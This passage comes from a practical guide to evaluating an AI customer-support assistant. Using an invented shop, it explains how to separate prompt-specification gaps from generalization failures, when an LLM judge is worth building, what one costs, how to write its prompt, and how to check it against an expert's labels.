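Some failures remain after the team has written the requirement down. A generalization failure is one that persists on some inputs although the prompt clearly asks for the right behaviour. Usually nobody can tell from a bad output alone which kind it is, but a simple test can:

1. State the requirement in the prompt, clearly enough that two people would agree on which outputs meet it.
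2. Run the new prompt on all the original inputs, including those that went well before.
3. Run it on fresh inputs that nobody looked at while writing the instruction.
4. Have the same person count the failures again, using the same definitions.

If the failure almost disappears from both sets, it was a specification gap. If it remains common in both, it is a generalization failure. If it disappears only from the original inputs, the new wording probably fits those examples too closely and needs to be more general.

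The shop adds four instructions and reruns its 100 conversations. As before, the example and its numbers are invented.

| Failure category | Instruction added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply too long | "Reply in at most three sentences, beginning with the answer." | 24 | 3 |
| Order link missing | "Whenever you mention an order, include its link." | 15 | 2 |
| Missed hand-over to a human | "Hand the customer over as soon as they ask for a person, or when another rule in the list below applies." | 12 | 9 |
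| Wrong date format | "Write the day before the month, as in 5 March." | 5 | 0 |

A hundred fresh conversations give similar counts. Long replies, missing links and wrong dates were specification gaps, and an afternoon's work on the prompt has removed nearly all of them. Missed hand-overs are almost as common as before. The assistant now reacts when a customer writes "let me speak to a human", but not when one writes "is there anybody there who can actually fix this?" Missed hand-overs make up 9 of the 14 remaining failures, and they are the only ones for which the shop might need a judge.

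Rerunning only the 56 conversations that failed would save time but overstate the improvement. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so some of those conversations would pass on a second try even with the old prompt. The rerun would also miss conversations that passed the first time by luck and would now fail. Running the old prompt again on all 100 conversations shows how much the counts move when the prompt stays the same.

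Conversations with several turns are awkward to rerun. If the assistant's first reply changes, the customer's recorded second message may no longer make sense. One solution is to replay the conversation up to the message before the failure and let the assistant write only the next reply. For a missed hand-over, the replay would stop right after the customer asks for a person.

The small counts also call for caution. If the new prompt repaired three hand-overs and broke none, the fall from 12 to 9 may be due to chance, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Some of the 9 may also be old failures that the first count missed because an overlong reply came before them. The manager can check this by counting how many of the original 12 still fail. The count of 0 in 100 for dates is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

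A failure can also persist for reasons unrelated to generalization. The assistant may have no tool for transferring a customer, or the order record may contain no link, and no instruction will fix either problem. The rule may also be underspecified, as it is if the manager and a colleague disagree about which conversations required a hand-over. Or other instructions may be keeping the assistant from following the rule. The developer can test this by running the same conversations with only the hand-over rules in the prompt. If the failures disappear, the prompt needs shortening or rearranging.

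The recount should be done in code wherever possible, for example for reply length, links and date formats, because an LLM judge may be far too generous. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which models had to satisfy ten instructions at once. They did so in 65.7% of answers according to an LLM judge, but in 21.3% according to a program that checked the same instructions.

### What a prompt fix can break

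Each instruction affects the whole output, including parts that were fine before. The shop's three-sentence limit might make the assistant drop the return deadline or the reason for refusing a refund. The manager's four categories wouldn't cover these omissions, because nobody had a reason to look for missing deadlines when the replies ran to five paragraphs.

In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested how harmless-sounding additions to a prompt affect different tasks. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each did three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied text with citations, and following assorted instructions about form. Code checked the results. Commey compared a minimal prompt with several extended ones. One added generic rules after the task, another used a full "improved" system prompt, and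 a third used general guidance worded to avoid conflict with the task. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

| Model and task | Minimal prompt | Generic rules | Full system prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
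| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but cut its score on cited answers from 26 to 9. A developer who tested only extraction would have thought the change was a big improvement. Llama's score on cited answers rose slightly under the same rules, so a drop on one model didn't mean a drop on another.

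The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. Chance could easily explain Llama's fall from 19 to 16, although the paper counts it as a decline. Many of the 30 cases were template variations on a smaller handwritten set, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent cases would, and each ran only once. Even so, a fall from 26 to 9 is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment can't show how often this happens with larger, newer models.

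Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026 in which an instruction much like the shop's made Claude Code perform worse. To make Claude Code less wordy, the company told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, and the change went live on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Two unrelated changes had caused some of the complaints.

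Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, which may explain why a length limit could make it worse at coding. The shop's assistant might also do worse under a limit if it works out a customer's refund in the text of its reply. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

The shop can't match this with its set of 100 conversations, where a fall from 90% good replies to 87% would be a difference of three conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, the shop would need about 1,800 conversations under each prompt, or fewer if it ran the same conversations under both. A small set can still catch large breakages, such as Qwen's lost citations. Commey suggests keeping between 50 and 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. The shop's set should include the 44 conversations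 that had no failure in the first count, because the shop can't tell whether a new instruction causes a failure if the reply already had it.

Old cases only test for problems that somebody has already thought of, so *AI Evals* recommends repeating error analysis after a significant prompt change, with at least 100 fresh traces in each round. The manager, who had never seen the assistant's short replies, may well find that some of them sound curt.

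## Deciding which remaining failures justify a judge

After the prompt fix, 14 of the shop's 100 conversations still fail, most of them because of a missed hand-over. For each failure category, the team can decide whether to build a judge by asking four questions in this order:

1. Does the failure persist after the prompt fix? If it has nearly gone, it doesn't need a judge.
2. Can code detect it? If so, a code check is enough.
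3. Will the team work on it repeatedly? If not, someone can read a sample of traces once.
4. Does a missed failure cost enough to pay for the judge? If not, the team should spend its time elsewhere.

The rule draws on *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?*, in which Husain and Shankar reserve judges for generalization failures that a team will work on repeatedly. In *AI Evals* they add a further criterion, the business value of catching the error. The order saves work because writing a code check takes minutes, while building a judge can take days. A failure that the new prompt fixed may still be worth a code check, in case a model update brings it back.

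Here is how the shop's four categories come out:

| Failure category | Failures left | Evaluator | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply too long | 3 | Code check | More than 60 words |
| Order link missing | 2 | Code check | A reply that mentions an order without the link stored in its record |
| Wrong date format | 0 | Code check | A month followed by a day, or a date written only in numbers |
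| Missed hand-over to a human | 9 | LLM judge | A customer who was entitled to a human and didn't get one |

The length check counts words because a program that counts sentences would treat the full stop in "No. 4471" as the end of one. It will let through a reply of four short sentences, which the manager can probably accept. The date check has to flag "March 5" but not "March 2026", and it rejects "03/05/2026" because either of the first two numbers could be the day. For each condition in a code check, Husain and Shankar ask for an example that should pass and one that should fail, plus any important edge cases. These strings and "5 March" make a reasonable test of the date check, and the developer can label them without an expert.

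Code can also check some parts of hand-overs. The trace records whether and when the assistant transferred the customer, and if a hand-over rule covers refunds above a certain amount, a program can check it against the order record. But code can't recognise "is there anybody there who can actually fix this?" as a request for a person. When Husain tried Anthropic's plugin on the apartment-leasing assistant, he found an evaluator that combined four call-transfer failures into one verdict. Only one of them, asking the caller for confirmation too often or not at all, needed a judge. Code could detect the others, such as the assistant talking after the transfer had begun. He would have preferred a separate evaluator for each failure.

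If a judge looks only for missed hand-overs, an assistant that transfers everybody would get a perfect score. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude app. Testing only questions that need a search could have produced a model that searches for almost everything, so the team also included questions that Claude should answer from what it knows. The shop can guard against excessive transfers by tracking the share of conversations that end in one, which takes a single database query.

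### What a judge costs

For a judge, Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure category, from an expert the team trusts. At the shop that means the support manager's time. Suppose the manager labels 150 traces at two minutes each, which takes 300 minutes, or 5 hours, once. Upkeep takes another 40 minutes a week, enough to reread 20 traces and compare the judge's verdicts with the manager's. Without a judge, the manager would read 100 traces a week, which takes 200 minutes. These figures are invented, like all the shop's numbers. The judge then saves 160 minutes a week, and the time it takes to repay its labels is

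labelling time ÷ (weekly reading time − weekly upkeep) = 300 ÷ (200 − 40) ≈ 1.9 weeks

If the shop wants to measure missed hand-overs only once, a judge isn't worth building, because the manager would spend 300 minutes labelling to avoid 200 minutes of reading. A judge would be worth building for a single very large job, such as finding every customer in an archive of 5,000 conversations who should have reached a human. Reading all those conversations would take 167 hours.

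The two-week figure depends heavily on its assumptions:

| Change to the example | Time before the judge saves anything | Saved per week | Weeks to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 minutes | 160 minutes | 2 |
| The developer needs 10 hours to build the judge | 900 minutes | 160 minutes | 6 |
| The manager finds 50 failures by reading random traces | 1,110 minutes | 160 minutes | 7 |
| The manager would have read only 30 traces a week | 300 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 |
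| The manager would have read only 20 traces a week | 300 minutes | 0 minutes | Never |

Finding enough failures is the work that teams are most likely to overlook. Husain and Shankar want at least 50 failing examples among the labels, but failures occur in 9% of conversations, so 150 random traces would contain about 14. The manager would have to read around 560 traces to find 50 failures. Searching for likely cases, such as long conversations without a transfer, would reduce the reading considerably, and the missed hand-overs that the manager has already found count towards the 50.

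The last row matters for small teams. Husain and Shankar suggest reading 10 to 20 traces a week between larger rounds of error analysis. If a team reads only this many, a judge won't save it any time. Replacing that reading with a judge would also be unwise, because a judge that checks hand-overs won't detect that the assistant has started quoting the wrong return deadline.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits of a judge. A judge can grade all of the shop's conversations instead of 100, and it can grade the replies to a new prompt before any customer sees them. But the calculation leaves out the judge's mistakes too, which make its counts less reliable than the manager's. The tools around a judge also need upkeep. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where developers could build and run such tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026, so teams that relied on it had to move.

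A judge is worth having only if the team uses its verdicts to change something, so the comparison should include the value of those changes as well as the time saved. Suppose 180 of the shop's 2,000 weekly conversations have a missed hand-over, and each missed hand-over costs €4 in lost business. If several rounds of prompt changes, each measured with the judge, halve the failures, the shop gains €360 a week. At 10 cents per missed hand-over it would gain €9, and the manager should work on something else. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* recommends the same kind of calculation, so that teams don't spend effort on improvements with little effect on the business.

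The answers can change after the team has built the judge. Once the judge passes every conversation, the team learns nothing new from it. Husain and Shankar suggest making the test cases harder and, if that doesn't help, running the judge less often or retiring it, starting with expensive judges. For example, they would run a judge of a new refund policy as often as possible while every case still fails. If every case passes a costly judge of answer quality, they would retire it or run it about every two weeks.

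### Cheaper classifiers

A judge that answers only PASS or FAIL is classifying, and generating text is an expensive way to classify. Typed decision models, which became available as judges in 2026, instead return a probability for each allowed answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight of them with five LLM judges of 2026 on the same prompts, each asking which of two answers was better. The median LLM judge cost 37 times as much as the median typed decision model and took six times as long, mostly because the prompt asked it for an explanation. A thousand judgments cost $0.02 to $0.20 with the typed decision models and $0.31 to $7.28 with the LLMs.

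These savings are trivial for the shop. At the median LLM price of $1.50 per thousand, judging 2,000 conversations a week costs $3. Long conversations could make that several times higher, but it would still be small next to the cost of 40 minutes of the manager's time. A typed decision model would cut the $3 to about 8 cents, but the manager would still have to label 150 traces, because *AI Evals* recommends checking any classifier against human labels, as with an LLM judge. A strong LLM could draft the labels, but Husain and Shankar want a person to confirm each one used to test a judge. A team that trains its own classifier may need more labels than it would for a judge.

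The lower price matters more at a million conversations a week, when it cuts the cost from $1,500 to $40. It also helps with automated prompt tuning, in which a program tries many versions of the judge's prompt and may need thousands of verdicts. But the team loses the judge's written explanation, which can help a developer see why a verdict was wrong. Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons between two answers, so their results don't show how well typed decision models give a pass or fail to a single conversation. These models also have their own biases, which a team would need to test for.

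### The dispute over writing evaluations first

The decision rule assumes that a team has a working assistant whose failures it can count. Some developers prefer evaluation-driven development, in which they write tests before building the feature. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, answer "Generally no" and advise, "Write evaluators for errors you discover, not errors you imagine." They argue that a language model can fail in too many ways for anyone to predict which will matter, so a team that starts with evaluators will measure the wrong things. They make an exception for constraints that are clear in advance, such as never mentioning competitors.

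Anthropic and OpenAI appear to recommend the opposite. Anthropic tells teams to "build evals to define planned capabilities before agents can fulfill them". OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* says, "Evaluate early and often. Write scoped tests at every stage", and calls it a mistake to wait until a product ships.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we look at what the companies want teams to write early. Anthropic's 20 to 50 starting tasks come from real failures, so a system must already have run and failed. Its workshop *Eval-driven agent development* (2026) starts with an unreliable agent and has participants write ten test cases for it. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) begins with experts writing down dozens of example inputs and the outputs they want. But it also has the team review 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and sort the errors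 into categories, which it too calls error analysis.

Writing a handful of test cases also takes much less work than building and validating a judge. The shop's developer could write ten conversations in which a customer asks for a person, then use code to check whether the assistant made the transfer. That would take perhaps an hour, so the shop would have wasted little time if half the cases turned out to be useless. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks for 150 expert labels before the first outputs exist. Anthropic recommends code wherever it will do the job and wants any LLM judge calibrated against human experts. OpenAI advises scaling up a judge once it consistently agrees with human annotators. The two companies therefore hardly disagree with Husain and Shankar about when to build a judge.

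They do disagree about features that don't exist yet. Anthropic argues that two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas about the edge cases, and that writing tests settles the matter before anyone builds the wrong thing. Husain and Shankar would point to criteria drift, since the participants in Shankar's study discovered their disagreement about hashtags only when grading a tweet that contained one. A test case with a model answer would have raised the same question only if somebody had thought to include a hashtag. Early tests can therefore settle the ambiguities a team foresees, but the team still needs to read outputs for the rest.

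Nobody in this dispute has compared teams that wrote tests first with teams that didn't. Anthropic's examples don't clearly support its advice. Claude Code began with quick changes based on feedback from employees and users. Its team later added evaluations, first for narrow matters such as concision and then for harder ones such as over-engineering. Bolt, which makes an AI tool for building apps, started its evaluations when its agent already had many users, and had a working evaluation system within three months. Both products had users before they had formal tests, though either might have done better with tests from the start.

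Sources disagree more sharply about how much human labelling a team needs. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations* advises developers to "Prioritize volume over quality", meaning that many automatically graded questions are better than a few graded carefully by hand. This makes sense when the grader's mistakes are random, because they average out over many cases. But if a judge consistently passes replies that the manager would fail, adding cases won't correct the error, and only comparison with human labels will reveal it.

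### Rare, severe failures

Waiting to observe a failure is a poor policy when a single occurrence does serious harm. Suppose the shop's assistant gives one customer's address to another in one conversation out of 10,000. The manager has a 1% chance of seeing this in 100 random traces. At 2,000 conversations a week, it would happen about once every five weeks. If each leak costs the shop €20,000, the expected loss is €4,000 a week. Missed hand-overs cost only €720 a week but are 900 times as common, so a team that ranked its failures by frequency alone would never get to the leaks.

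Here Husain and Shankar partly relax the rule about observed errors. In *AI Evals* they ask the team to trigger a critical error at least once by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system fail) before building an evaluator for it. This keeps teams from working on imaginary dangers and gives them a real example to test the evaluator on. OpenAI goes slightly further and tells teams to include or invent rare edge cases where a mistake would be serious. With either approach, the shop can test for address leaks before a customer receives a stranger's address.

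Failing to trigger the error is only weak evidence that it won't happen. Even if the developer's attempts were as representative as a random sample of what customers might write, 300 attempts without the error would still be compatible with an error rate of 1%. The harm is large enough that a simple code check is worth having even if red-teaming finds nothing. A program can compare any address in a reply with the addresses on the customer's own account and block the reply if they don't match. Husain and Shankar call a check that runs before the user sees the output a guardrail. They say guardrails should be fast and should rarely block good replies, which usually rules out an LLM judge. A judge that runs overnight would only find the leak after it had happened.

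Some severe failures need judgment. If the shop sells cleaning products, the assistant might tell a customer that two of them are safe to mix when they aren't, and no simple pattern will catch every way of saying so. At one real failure every five weeks, the shop would need almost five years to collect 50 to label, so most of the failing examples would have to come from red-teaming or the expert's own writing. Those examples may be easier to recognise than the failures real customers run into.

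False alarms are another difficulty. If one conversation in 10,000 is a real failure, a judge that correctly passes 99% of good conversations would still flag about 100 good ones for each failure. The manager could read those in 40 minutes a week, which is reasonable if the harm is grave. A judge that correctly passed only 90% would produce about 1,000 false alarms, which would take nearly seven hours a week to read. It is more practical to run such a judge before each release on a fixed set of conversations designed to provoke the failure. Husain and Shankar suggest this schedule for a judge that checks whether a legal assistant reveals confidential information. They would run it even when every case already passes, and would keep making the cases harder.

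## Writing the judge

The shop has one failure left that needs a judge. A first version of the prompt takes perhaps an hour to write, and the support manager has to supply most of the important content.

### One failure category, pass or fail

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar say the most common mistake is to make one judge catch too many kinds of error. If the shop's judge rated overall quality and the manager disagreed with its verdict, the developer wouldn't know whether the disagreement was about the hand-over, the tone or a wrong delivery date. If the judge checks only hand-overs, the developer has just one definition to correct. Anthropic also recommends a separate judge for each dimension.

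Asking for several separate verdicts in one call is cheaper than making a call for each, and the evidence against it is weak. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), judges of images and text that graded several criteria in one pass tended to favour the same answer on all of them, even when told to treat each criterion separately. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar halo effect in essay scoring, but on two sets of essays no judge showed a stronger effect than the more affected of two human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared single and separate calls on about 5,000 verdicts from each of three recent models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Overall accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points, in favour of the single call, while separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. A team with many categories can therefore try one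 call, provided each category keeps its own definition and verdict.

Husain and Shankar want every verdict to be a pass or a fail. On a numeric scale, it is hard to tell a 3 from a 4, and they find that people choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. Pass or fail suits the shop because a customer who was entitled to a human either reached one or didn't.

Scales can capture partial success, though. Anthropic points out that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, yet a single pass/fail judgment would treat them alike. Husain and Shankar would use several pass/fail checks and count the passes, for instance "4 out of 5 expected facts included". This works when quality divides into parts, but it's awkward for qualities such as how well a text reads.

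They also say that scales need larger samples to detect a difference, but this is only true if people use the scale erratically. If quality follows a normal distribution and graders rate it accurately, converting their ratings to pass or fail at the midpoint means you need about 57% more traces (a factor of π/2) to detect a small improvement.

The experiments don't settle the matter, because they rarely compare a scale with a judge that was asked for pass or fail:

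- Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the two groups, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. On the 0–5 scale it was only 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for open-ended chat answers. They did not test pass/fail.
- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) recommends keeping a middle verdict of 0.5, because removing it completely reshuffled a ranking of judges. But the researchers removed it afterwards by counting every 0.5 as correct, which rewarded the judges that hedged most.
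- In *SLR-Eval* (2026), pairs of LLM judgments agreed 94.1% of the time on two labels and 92.3% on three. Merging two labels can never lower this figure, so the gain says little about which form is better.

Scales add a problem because a judge and a person may use them differently. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, human raters put 36% of their grades for one set of learners' essays in the top two of five levels, while none of the three LLM judges put more than 4.2% there. The paper's tentative explanation is that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. A team that needs to track gradual changes in writing quality may still want a scale, and 0–5 is a reasonable choice, but each level needs a definition and examples.

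### A definition and the expert's critiques

Pass and fail need a definition too. Anthropic's test is whether two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the manager hesitates over a conversation, the definition has a gap, and the manager's decision should go into the prompt as a borderline case. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed criteria made judges more consistent when the prompt's wording changed, but hardly improved how well they told good outputs from bad.

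Examples can convey what a definition leaves out. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes how Husain built a judge for Honeycomb's database queries. Its prompt included three critiques by the company's domain expert, Phillip Carter. In one case, a user had asked for a count per hour but the query covered only one hour, and Carter explained that a useful hourly pattern needs at least ten hours. His critique gave the judge an unwritten preference that a model would be unlikely to guess.

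Husain then sent Carter a spreadsheet with each request, the query, and the judge's critique and verdict. Carter filled in his own critiques and verdicts, Husain revised the judge's prompt, and after three rounds the judge agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time. About half the queries were bad, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with him about 50% of the time. Carter also realized that he "wasn't being consistent" about how he judged certain edge cases.

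This is one consultant's account, from 2024, of one project that went well. Husain doesn't say how many queries there were, or whether the final figure came from queries that weren't used in the revisions. Carter also saw the judge's critiques as he worked, which may have moved his verdicts towards the judge's, as GPT-4's suggestions did with Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since Carter had been inconsistent. The shop can avoid this ambiguity by having the manager label each conversation before seeing the judge's verdict.

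Husain says most mistakes in judge prompts involve the examples. People leave out the critiques or make them too terse, choose examples that are too similar, or omit information the expert used.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured how rubrics and examples affect a judge's accuracy. The judges were small Qwen 3 models that chose the better of two answers. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the largest, which has 4 billion parameters. In the "Thinking" column, the model reasons at length before answering. In the other three columns, it does not.

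| Type of question | Plain prompt | With a rubric | With seven examples | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 69.4 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 96.1 |
| Compute, relative to plain prompt | 1 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 1.8 |

The rubric helped most on safety, where it worked better than thinking. The safety rubrics spelled out what a correct refusal contains and also penalised refusing harmless requests. Hand-overs are a similar problem, because the judge has to apply a policy with exceptions. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did slightly worse on safety with the rubric than without it, so a judge needs some ability to use a definition.

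Seven examples raised average accuracy by 4.5 points, and three raised it by 3.1. The examples contained only a verdict, so the experiment doesn't test Husain's advice to include critiques. The eightfold compute figure overstates the expense for a team that pays for an API, since providers often charge less for text repeated across calls.

### The complete prompt

Here is a judge prompt for the shop, with invented rules and examples. The program replaces the words in braces.

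> You will read one conversation between a customer and an online shop's assistant. Decide only whether the assistant missed a hand-over to a human agent.
>
> The assistant must hand the customer over if the customer asks for a person or reports that a product has injured somebody.
>
> Borderline cases:
>
> - An indirect request counts, such as "is there anybody there who can actually fix this?"
> - Anger alone is not a request for a person.
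> - The assistant may ask for the order number once before the transfer. Any other delay is a FAIL.
> - A promise to transfer the customer doesn't count as a transfer. Rely on the transfer log.
> - If the assistant transferred a customer who didn't need it, answer PASS, because another check covers this.
>
> Ignore the length, tone and formatting of the assistant's replies.
>
> Example 1. The customer's parcel is lost. After two replies about tracking, she writes, "Can someone real look at this?" The assistant sends the tracking link again. The log shows no transfer. Critique: "Someone real" means a human agent, so the assistant should have transferred her instead of repeating the link. FAIL
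>
> Example 2. The customer is furious about a late delivery and calls the shop useless. The assistant apologises in five long paragraphs and gives a new date. The log shows no transfer. Critique: The customer complains but never asks for a person or mentions an injury, so no rule required a transfer. PASS
>
> Example 3. The customer asks for an agent. The assistant replies that a colleague will take over. The log shows no transfer. Critique: The customer asked directly, and the assistant promised a transfer that never happened. FAIL
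>
> Conversation: {messages}
>
> Transfer log: {transfers}
>
> Write a critique of one or two sentences that names the message that decided the verdict. Then write PASS or FAIL on the last line. If part of the conversation or the log is missing and you can't tell, write UNKNOWN instead.

The manager has an unwritten preference for short replies, but a code check already counts long ones, so the prompt tells the judge to "Ignore the length, tone and formatting of the assistant's replies". Without this instruction, the judge might fail the second example for its five paragraphs, or pass a missed hand-over because the reply was thorough and polite. The second example reinforces the instruction, but the judge may still not follow it, so the shop has to test for a length preference.

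The prompt leaves out most of the trace, including the assistant's instructions and the product pages it looked up. Husain and Shankar advise giving a judge only what it needs to detect its one failure, because irrelevant text can make it worse. A developer who is unsure what the judge needs can remove one piece at a time and see whether agreement with the human labels falls. The transfer log has to stay because the third example would look like a success without it. The shop's rule about large refunds isn't in the prompt because code can check the amount.

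As Anthropic advises, the judge can answer UNKNOWN when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent an answer. UNKNOWN isn't a middle grade, and someone should read the conversations that get it, which will probably be few. Rao and Callison-Burch gave their judges a similar option, and three larger models they also tested used it in less than 1% of cases.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

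The prompt puts the critique before the verdict because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end. A critique written after the verdict can't affect it, only justify it.

Reasoning before giving a verdict clearly helps small models on some tasks. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points while using 1.8 times the compute. The judge's verdicts also changed less often when the researchers added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer.

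But gains varied widely around that average, with 19 points on reasoning questions and only 1 on ordinary chat. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most with maths and code, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made judgments worse. In some of the cases examined, judges considered things irrelevant to the question while reasoning, which is another reason to tell the judge what to ignore.

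Results for stronger models are less encouraging. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three judges at the default reasoning effort and again at high effort. Overall accuracy changed by half a point or less, while costs rose by 24% to 108%. They never switched reasoning off, so the experiment shows only that extra reasoning didn't help. They also tested Jev, a typed decision model that writes no reasoning. In six comparisons on pass/fail criteria, Jev was significantly more accurate than the LLM judge three times and never significantly less accurate. Jev is a different model, so this doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it suggests that many pass/fail questions don't need much reasoning.

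The shop should therefore keep the default effort. If its judge already reasons before it answers, the written critique may not improve the verdict. It is still worth including because it is only two sentences long and gives the developer a place to start investigating when the manager disagrees with the verdict.

### Choosing the model

Husain and Shankar recommend starting with the most capable model, because it makes the prompt easier to develop, and then trying cheaper ones to see how much accuracy they lose. The loss may be small. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra cost eight times as much as Luna, from the same model family, and was 2.1 points more accurate. Without the learners' essays, the difference was 0.5 points, which could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the newer and cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash.

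The judge can be the same model that runs the assistant. Husain and Shankar consider this usually acceptable for a narrow pass/fail question, because the judge is doing a different task from the assistant and human labels will show whether it does that task well. Li and colleagues cite research showing that models score their own text too highly, which is a serious concern for a judge that rates writing.

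For the shop, favouritism is a smaller worry than the judge sharing the assistant's blind spots. If the assistant doesn't recognise "is there anybody there who can actually fix this?" as a request for a person, the same model might miss it again as a judge. The judge has an advantage, since its prompt asks about exactly this and gives an example. Switching to another company's model may not help much. When Jev was confidently wrong about a criterion with graded levels, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. If several models make the same mistake, the developer should suspect the definition or the labels first.

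### Automated prompt tuning

Once the shop has labelled conversations, a program can revise the judge's prompt. A well-known method is *GEPA* (2025), which works roughly like this:

1. Score the starting prompt on a set of labelled traces, and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool, favouring any that does best on at least one trace. This keeps a prompt that handles an unusual case well even if its average is lower.
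3. Run that prompt on a small batch of traces, and collect the judge's critiques and verdicts along with the human labels.
4. Have a language model read these, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If it does better, score it on the full set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average score.

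Scoring 50 new prompts on 60 traces each requires 3,000 verdicts, which cost about $4.50 at the median LLM price in Lukassen and colleagues' comparison. In 2024 Husain wrote that he had had little success with prompt optimisers and usually adjusted prompts by hand. He and Shankar now consider automated tuning useful, but only after someone has read a few disagreements.

They give this advice because a tuner can change only the prompt. Suppose the developer forgot to give the judge the transfer log. The judge would pass every conversation in which the assistant promised a transfer that never happened, and the tuner would try one wording after another without finding the cause. A person would see the problem after reading two or three cases. Wrong labels are worse, because the tuner treats them as correct. If Husain had used a tuner at Honeycomb, it would have fitted the prompt to the inconsistencies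 in Carter's labels, and Carter might never have noticed them.

The manager should also read the tuned prompt. If the shop found most of its failing examples by searching for long conversations without a transfer, tuning may add the rule "fail long conversations without a transfer" because it agrees well with the labels. Labels held back for a final test wouldn't expose this shortcut if they came from the same search, but the manager would spot it immediately in the prompt.

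## Checking the judge against human labels

To find out how often the shop's judge prompt gives the right verdict, the developer runs it on conversations that the support manager has already labelled, then measures the share of failures it catches (the TPR) and the share of good conversations it passes (the TNR). The code checks for length, links and dates don't need this step, because they test conditions directly and involve no judgment to compare with a person's.

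### Splitting the labels

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar divide the labelled examples into three sets. The last column shows an invented split for the shop.

| Set | Share of labels | Use | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt examples | 10–20% | May appear in the judge's prompt | 40 |
| Development set | 40–45% | Finding mistakes and revising the judge | 100 |
| Test set | 40–45% | One final measurement | 100 |

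The three worked examples in the shop's judge prompt must come from the 40. If they came from the test set, the judge would be grading conversations whose answers it had already seen. Very similar conversations, such as two from the same customer about the same parcel, should go into the same set.

Husain and Shankar recommend 30 to 50 failures and 30 to 50 good outputs in each of the development and test sets, where possible. The two sets together then need at least 60 failures, more than the 50 that Husain and Shankar give as a minimum. The shop chooses the upper end of the range and labels 240 conversations, half of them missed hand-overs. That is 90 more conversations than in the cost estimate, and labelling them takes the manager another three hours.

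Finding 120 failures at random would mean reading about 1,300 conversations, so most will come from searching, and the TPR will depend on which failures the search finds. Many old failures date from before the prompt fix, when the assistant missed even "let me speak to a human". Now it mostly misses indirect requests, which are harder for the judge too, so a test set full of old failures would make the judge look better than it is. The good conversations should come from random traffic, because searching for near misses would make the TNR too low.

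### Reading disagreements and revising

The work then goes as follows:

1. Run the judge on the development set and calculate both rates.
2. Read every conversation on which the judge and the manager disagree, and find out why.
3. Change whatever caused the disagreement, and run the judge again.
4. When the rates are good enough, or stop improving, run the judge once on the test set.

Suppose the judge at first catches 38 of the 50 failures in the development set and passes 45 of the 50 good conversations. The developer and the manager read the 17 disagreements:

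| Cause | Cases | Repair |
|---|---|---|
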